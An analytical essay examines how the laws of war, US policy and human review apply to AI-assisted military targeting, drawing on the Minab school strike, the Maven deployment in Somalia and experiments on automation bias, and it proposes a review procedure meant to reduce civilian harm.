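*Additional Protocol I* is a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Under Article 52(2), a building is a lawful target, or "military objective", only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Everything else is a civilian object. Because the test depends on the circumstances at the time, a converted site's past use as a barracks is not enough to make it a target today.

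Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or a school. If there is doubt whether such a place is being used to contribute to military action, an attacker must presume that it isn't.

Article 57 applies even when nobody doubts how a site is used. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that using data that is years out of date is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is a fixed building whose new use is visible in unclassified images.

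The presumption applies only when there is doubt, and a wrong label can remove that doubt. A planner who reads "naval facility" in an official record may not doubt it. The duty to verify is then the more important protection, because it requires the planner to look for evidence that the record is wrong.

### Which states the rules bind

By 2023, 177 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they must still follow customary law, which consists of rules that states generally observe because they consider them obligatory.

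Just Security describes the two-part test and the duty to verify as customary law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats verification as a duty of US forces in the 2026 war. But Nasu and Watts call the presumption's customary status "unsettled" and point out that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) left it out of the formal rules in its study of customary law, though the study's commentary is favorable to it.

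In 2015, the first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected. It also warned that such a presumption would demand too much certainty in combat and might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders now "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

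Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The update also added a section on verifying targets. Krass wrote that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments, and that the Manual gives the department's views, not necessarily those of the whole government. The department could presumably reverse itself again without Congress's approval.

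Lawyers disagree about how much the change matters. Michael Meier, a Pentagon lawyer, said the presumption already reflected US practice, but another contributor to Articles of War questioned the evidence for this. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, found that the update created confusion about how to carry it out.

The rules also depend on people to apply them. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the current administration has removed senior military lawyers and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped limit harm to civilians. An unchanged manual may therefore protect civilians less than it did in 2023.

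### How much doubt is enough

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Nasu and Watts collect several answers from national manuals and from a manual on air and missile warfare that experts drew up at Harvard:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | "In case of doubt", with no degree given |
| United Kingdom | "Substantial doubt" |
| Norway | Doubt weighed against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking |
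| Harvard manual | Reasonable grounds to believe the object "has become and remains" a military objective |
| United States since 2023 | Presume protection unless available information "indicates" a military objective |

If any doubt at all were enough, a 1 per cent chance that a building was civilian would trigger the presumption, and few attacks could go ahead. A lawyer who has advised on targets complained in Articles of War that doubt "almost always exists" in targeting, but that the revised US Manual doesn't specify how much certainty would overcome the presumption. A footnote in the Manual adds only that combat doesn't follow courtroom rules of evidence.

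Norway's approach resembles the earlier calculation of when to act on a flag, so an attacker following it should need to be very certain before attacking a fixed building. The Harvard wording is useful for converted sites because the word "remains" means that evidence of present use is needed.

None of these standards gives a percentage, so someone has to decide whether the probability stated in an intelligence report meets them. On the scale US analysts use, a report that a site is "likely" to be military leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it isn't. If the site is a school, it would be hard to deny that this is substantial doubt.

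### A working school

A school is the clearest case because the treaty names it. If an old record shows a naval base and a recent image shows a playground, the site's use is in doubt. The attacker then needs evidence that the school is now in military use, because being next to a base doesn't make it a target.

A planner who has seen only the record may honestly believe the building is military. According to Just Security, the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough to make an attack lawful, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The dispute is then about whether it was reasonable to trust the record. Under Just Security's reading, failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate violation.

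Whether such a failure is also a war crime is more disputed. According to Just Security, an error from outdated database entries falls well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. Her argument is stronger if commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources claim, because they would then have less excuse for the error.

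Bo also argues that giving an AI targeting system outdated data, when users could have configured it to check the data's age, would breach the duty to take precautions. If courts accepted this, the duty would cover how people set up the software as well as the final decision to strike.

### A museum in an old battery

The museum with four launchers on its pads is a civilian object, because launchers on display contribute nothing to military action. The presumption should cover it too, because the treaty's list of examples isn't complete and Dinstein (2022), in *Objects Endowed with Special Protection*, describes cultural property as a typical civilian object.

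The presumption may not help in practice, though. Nasu and Watts read it as applying only to doubts about an object's use. A planner who mistakes the museum for a working battery will probably treat it as military by nature, without asking whether someone has converted it. Only verification, such as a search for the museum's website, would expose the error.

Some historical sites have extra protection under the 1954 Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property. Iran, Israel and, since 2009, the United States are parties. The convention covers monuments, archaeological sites and other property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", as well as museums that hold such property. Parties must not attack these places, or use them in ways likely to expose them to damage, unless military necessity "imperatively requires" it. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I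 contains a similar ban on attacking historic monuments that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage.

A famous star-shaped fort might well qualify for the convention's protection, but a small missile museum would probably have only the ordinary protection of a civilian object. The convention has a blue-and-white shield for marking protected sites, but marking is generally optional, and a small sign on a wall won't show in a satellite image. A report shouldn't treat the absence of a shield as evidence that a site is unprotected.

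### An unmarked warehouse

It may be unclear whether the treaty's presumption applies to an unmarked warehouse. Nasu and Watts exclude from the presumption things that people don't normally use for civilian purposes alone, such as means of transport and communication facilities. A warehouse can hold flour or artillery shells, so one lawyer might compare it to a shop, which is normally civilian, and another to a railway, which often serves both civilians and armies.

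An attacker must still pass the two-part test, which *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies to civilian infrastructure generally. The mere possibility that a building contains weapons is not enough, since almost any large building could. Even the 2015 US Manual, which rejected the presumption, prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". If the warehouse held weapons last month but no longer does, destroying it may no longer offer a definite advantage.

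The US Manual now applies its presumption to all objects, not just those that are normally civilian, so on paper the warehouse has clearer protection under the Pentagon's guidance than under the treaty, which the United States hasn't ratified. But a report that calls the building a "probable arms depot" may be enough to "indicate" a military objective, especially if the commander can't see that the label was based on a row of lorries.

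### Rules for the label itself

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, which excludes photographing a building or putting it on a watch list. The treaty's targeting rules also apply only in armed conflict or occupation, so they don't cover an analyst who labels a site in peacetime, even if a commander relies on that label years later.

Article 57 also contains a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Just Security interprets this duty as covering planning as well as the strike. That would include a wartime target list, but probably not a general list of places worth photographing. US targeting doctrine requires officers to check a site's current status instead of accepting an earlier label, but they make this check when they are developing a target.

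Just Security suggests that US prosecutors could charge someone with dereliction of duty for neglecting to update a record. The charge doesn't require any intent to hit a school, but prosecutors would have to show that a particular person was responsible for the record. It applies only to uniformed personnel, so they couldn't use it against a civilian analyst or a software company.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known American policy on military AI. It requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for weapon systems, but expressly excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It would normally not cover an imaging satellite or a program that writes threat assessments, even if a missile later hits the site in the assessment.

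CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring targeting software such as Maven closer to the directive's testing rules, but it might still leave out a program that only recommends more surveillance. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but public reports don't make clear whether it has done so.

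The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) came closest to setting a rule for the reports themselves. It barred agencies from distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. It also classed the use of AI alone to produce finished intelligence as "high impact". Agencies had to test AI systems used this way in realistic conditions, examine the quality of their data and train staff not to rely on them too much. Officials could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time.

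Even this framework had a large gap, because a report no longer depended "solely" on AI if an analyst contributed anything to it. Readers could also learn from the warning how an agency had produced a report, but not whether anyone had recently confirmed the site's function.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) rescinded the memorandum behind the framework "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework, though NSPM-11 doesn't name it. NSPM-11 also called for a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, but there is no clear public sign of one. NGA's "machine-generated" border serves the same purpose as the old warning, but it may now be only the agency's own practice. Directive 203's standards for analytic writing still require agencies to describe their sources and assumptions.

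The new order requires AI systems to be reliable and asks for standard testing methods. Its detailed promises on civil liberties concern Americans, and it gives no procedure for correcting a wrong label on a foreign school. The White House says the changes remove bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the order's commitments on rights as "lip service".

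The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't fill the gap. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a company. A product sold for both targeting and disaster relief can still fall under the Act for its civilian uses. The Act also requires publishers to disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That could cover a company's public post about a supposed missile base, but disclosure doesn't ensure that the site was identified correctly.

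A good reason not to extend the legal presumption to surveillance is that agencies would lose a safe way to resolve doubt if they had to presume every doubtful site was civilian and stop looking. A more suitable rule would let them watch the site but require them to record the doubt, the date of the last confirmation and the evidence behind the label, and to pass all three on with any report. A commander later considering an attack would then know what still needed checking.

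## What human review catches and what it misses

Officials often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output before anyone acts on it. The case for this rests on three premises: finding some errors takes knowledge that isn't in the image, a person can get that knowledge, and others can hold that person accountable for the decision. Each premise is true of some reviews but not others.

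### The case for a human reviewer

The cotton mill at Al-Hasakah supports the premise about outside knowledge, since no overhead image could show what its builders had intended. A 2019 attack in Syria also supports it, because Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle but the image couldn't show why the vehicle was there. Shabibi (2026) describes the attack in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, written for the Intercept and Airwars. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when the software detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press.

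This is a reason to use outside sources, but not necessarily to use people. Software can also search public maps and websites for information on thousands of sites.

People can also find information that isn't online, as Krüger did by phoning the companies that had equipped the mill. But they need time, access and somewhere useful to report what they find. An analyst noticed the school in Minab, but that information never reached the target database.

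Accountability depends on records. In February 2024 US airstrikes hit a series of sites in Iraq. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command said it "did not know" about AI's use in these strikes. If Central Command can't establish whether software helped choose a target, it will struggle to establish who checked the software's work. Even when the military investigates, the public may never learn the result. The Pentagon opened a second review of the attack on Barakat's vehicle and never released its findings.

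### The case against relying on review

People also make mistakes without AI. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a paper from the US research organisation CNA, describes a pilot who matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

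Review also takes time. At ten minutes each, the 2,079 flags in the earlier worked example would take about 346 hours, or nearly nine working weeks for one analyst. The novices who reviewed missile-site candidates in China needed only about a second for each, but they just had to recognise a shape, which is quicker than finding out whether anyone still uses a site.

The shortage of time is partly a choice. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,170 hours, or a month of full-time work for 14 people. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible. A command that uses all the time it saves to add targets will have no more time to check each one. Staff numbers matter too. Officials involved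 in the Pentagon's review of Minab listed staffing cuts among the causes, according to Erfan's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

Careful reviewers can't make up for a low standard of proof. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, cites media investigations that found Israeli forces had not sufficiently corroborated AI-recommended targets in Gaza. Early reports said reviewers had only seconds for each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, giving reviewers more time for each target might have changed little.

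### Experiments on automation bias

The most tested objection to human review is that people defer to machines. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation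 was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to follow its advice, but that further knowledge makes them more cautious.

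But a person who changes an answer may be replacing a wrong one with a right one. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment. They deferred to human analysts as well as to the AI. When the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, people followed the human analyst more often than the AI.

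Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The rate was 9.0 per cent among 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study.

These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The study estimates that 8 per cent of cadets' answers and 18 per cent of the public's followed the AI when it was wrong, after adjusting for factors such as skill at the task. This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but the experiment can't show whether military training caused the difference. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source was well tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

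The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Only about half of the advice was correct, so a true figure of 45 per cent would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It would also make algorithm aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias.

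Identifying an aircraft in seven seconds is very different from studying a compound. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues used tasks closer to searching satellite images. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, they asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated detector drew boxes around possible targets. Without the detector, people were right 79 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose even with a detector that was right only half the time, and rose further with better detectors.

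The more accurate the detector was, the fewer of its mistakes people caught. They did worst on targets the detector had missed, often overlooking more than half of them, because finding one meant searching the whole image, while catching a false alarm only required looking inside the box the detector had drawn. Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

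Looking inside the box works well when the image contains the answer. It works less well for a museum with launchers on its pads, because the reviewer will see real launchers. People may be good at catching false alarms about shapes but poor at catching those about what a site is used for.

In another task, participants looked for nuclear cooling towers among other tall structures. Wrong boxes made novices less accurate than they were with no help, but didn't harm the performance of a small group of nuclear experts. The researchers warn that experts may act more like novices when they face unfamiliar technology. An imagery analyst who knows missile batteries well may know little about sewage works.

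Radiologists are experts who interpret images every day, and they too can be misled by a trusted system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

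| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, so these figures don't predict how often a radiologist would make mistakes with a real product. They do suggest that experience reduces mistakes but doesn't prevent them all.

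*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a more recent study, which used a commercial AI system and 60 mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists using it found 39 per cent of the cancers, compared with 71 per cent without it. When the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists using it correctly cleared 39 per cent of the cases, compared with 21 per cent without it. There were only 14 cases of each kind but, as at Sandia, people coped better with the AI's false alarms than with its misses.

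People may defer more to fluent writing. The Brennan Center argues that AI-written analysis can be persuasive even when it is false, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw a language model's wrong estimates of cancer risk. They changed their recommended action to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly. A reviewer might similarly agree that the museum's launchers haven't moved for months but still approve "high threat, continue monitoring".

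Other studies are more favourable to human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases with an AI assistant. They followed some of its bad advice but caught most of its mistakes, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to care about the result. The bias may therefore be weaker in a real office, but the radiology results suggest it doesn't disappear.

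No public experiment seems to have tested how well imagery analysts review AI-written site labels. In the nearest experiment, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before a 30-minute training session and rose by 9 percentage points after it, according to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. They improved largely because they mistook fewer real pictures for fakes. The experiment shows that training can help working analysts, but it gave them no AI advice to accept or reject.

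### US strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

Evidence from actual operations is much harder to interpret. Maven's image-recognition software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the investigation for the Intercept, examines what happened to civilian harm afterwards. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures in the first three rows:

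| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had so few strikes that the difference could be due to chance.

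Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would harm no civilians, and lower-ranking commanders could approve attacks. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI.

It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that special operators in Somalia found Maven useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for much of the two years, it can't explain much of the rise. Shabibi, by contrast, notes that the military trained its first Maven models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

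Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either, despite what the Intercept's headline suggests. The figures also mainly concern drone video of people and vehicles, which poses different problems from labelling a building in a satellite image.

Repeating the comparison with current software would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia between January and early December 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

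### The argument that AI can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of military AI reply that better information should save civilians. In response to the Somalia investigation, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in wartime. CNA makes a more specific argument. Its researchers analysed several thousand incidents to identify how civilian harm happens, so that developers could design tools for those problems. For example, a program that compared the location of a reported threat with the place a pilot was about to attack might have caught the pilot's mistake.

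Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The software always checks the No Strike List, the military's list of protected civilian sites. Users choose the search radius, any other data sources and how often to repeat the search. Other AI tools can look for signs of civilians in videos, news reports and social media posts, which a person would struggle to review in the time available.

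The software could plausibly reduce errors like the one in Minab, as long as one of its sources lists the school and it also searches the target itself. But Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the No Strike List can be out of date, just as the target database can. The article gives no figures on how many civilian sites the software has caught or missed.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help but sees a tension between its speed and the need to assess an area thoroughly. David Deptula, a retired general who supports such tools, doubts they would be useful in a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects important military targets there to be far from civilians. That may be true of buried command posts, but a list that long would probably also include many ordinary buildings.

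### Changes to Maven since Minab

Since the strike on the school, Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office to revise the Maven Smart System in dozens of ways. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, says that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

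These changes address the right problem. Before the war, commanders reportedly bypassed general alerts about old intelligence. A specific message that a public map lists the target as a school would be harder to ignore. But no public information shows how many wrong labels the new checks catch, or what planners must do when a check finds one.

Maven also can't correct the official database by itself. This is a reasonable precaution, because an automatic correction could be wrong, but it means the old label will come back each time someone loads the record until a person changes it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly mistake.

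Software is most useful for checking other software when it brings in new evidence. A second model looking at the same picture of the museum may repeat the first one's mistake, as the earlier calculations on correlated errors showed. A program that searches public maps for a museum at those coordinates is much more likely to catch it. Software is also good at mechanical checks, such as finding records whose function nobody has confirmed for years, or sentences in a report that match no detection.

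Such checks could also save reviewers time. Suppose a program finds a civilian use on public maps for half of the 1,998 false alarms in the worked example. If reviewers spend one minute on each of these and ten minutes on everything else, total review time falls from 346 hours to 197. The risk is that a real battery with a misleading map entry would also get only one minute of review.

A check that finds nothing can mislead people too. The radiologists searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing, and planners might do the same when Maven reports no inconsistency. The software should therefore list which sources it searched and how old they were.

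### A review procedure

The following procedure is for a fixed site when there are at least a few hours to check it. The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Read the image before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments in other fields; reduces deference but doesn't remove it |
| Write down the best civilian explanation | Reasoning, with indirect support from research on automation bias |
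| Confirm the site's function from a second source | Past cases, but no controlled test |
| Add known civilian sites to the queue | Reasoning and ordinary statistics |
| Let the reviewer remove a label | Reasoning from the Minab case |
| Record the outcome | Reasoning; experiments already depend on such records |

The reviewer should write down what is visible in the image and what the site might be before seeing the AI's label, threat level or recommendation. A reviewer who has already read "missile battery" may look only for launchers. The 2025 paper *Human-AI Complementarity* cites experiments in which making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI advice. Examining the image first also keeps analysts in practice. Trajectory Magazine's *Human-On-The-Loop* argues that analysts who look at fewer images may lose their feel for subtle signatures.

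Reading an image before seeing the AI's assessment only partly protects analysts from the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before seeing an AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, its feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points. An agency should therefore keep the analyst's first answer on record and require a written reason for any change.

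Giving people smaller questions may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI was unsure of its answer. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted wrong ones more often than not. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they gave people parts of the problem without showing them the AI's answers. In the museum example, one reviewer could check whether the launchers have moved, and another could look for the site on public maps.

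Next, the reviewer should write down the best civilian explanation and a prediction that would distinguish it from the military one, as in the rewritten museum report. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the designs that best counter automation bias make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. That supports this step in general, though nobody seems to have tested this exact instruction on imagery reports.

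The reviewer should then confirm the site's function from a source that doesn't depend on the same image or database, such as a local website, a recent ground photograph or a person who knows the site. If no second source exists, the reviewer should mark the function as unconfirmed.

The agency also needs to measure how accurate its reviewers are, which it can do by mixing confirmed civilian sites into the queue without telling the reviewers which ones. These should include difficult look-alikes and converted sites, because easy sites such as housing estates reveal little about a reviewer's skill. If a reviewer correctly clears all of 60 such sites, their true error rate on similar sites is probably below 5 per cent. Checking 60 sites at ten minutes each adds ten hours to the 346.

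The test should also include some confirmed military sites, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the queue contains only sites the AI flagged, the reviewer knows part of the AI's answer before opening the image. Adding sites the AI didn't flag makes the reviewer less sure of that answer. The test sites need a hidden marker that keeps them out of operational lists, so that a reviewer's mistake in a test can't put a real school on a target list.

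A reviewer who finds an error must be able to stop others from using the label. At Minab, noticing the school was not enough. The reviewer should be able to change the site's listed function to "unconfirmed" at once in every system that uses the record, and that change should suspend any planned strike that depends on it. A second analyst can then investigate. Because a mistaken reviewer could protect a real missile battery, the entry should stay in the database, and the agency can keep watching the site. A commander who wants to restore the label should have to sign a statement of the new evidence for it.

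The agency should record the AI's answer, the model version, the reviewer's answers before and after seeing the AI's, the sources the reviewer checked and what the site turned out to be. It can then count how often seeing the AI's answer led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer. The agency should also check cleared sites later, or it won't discover the real batteries that reviewers rejected. After a strike, it should also record whether AI helped select the target and whom the strike harmed.
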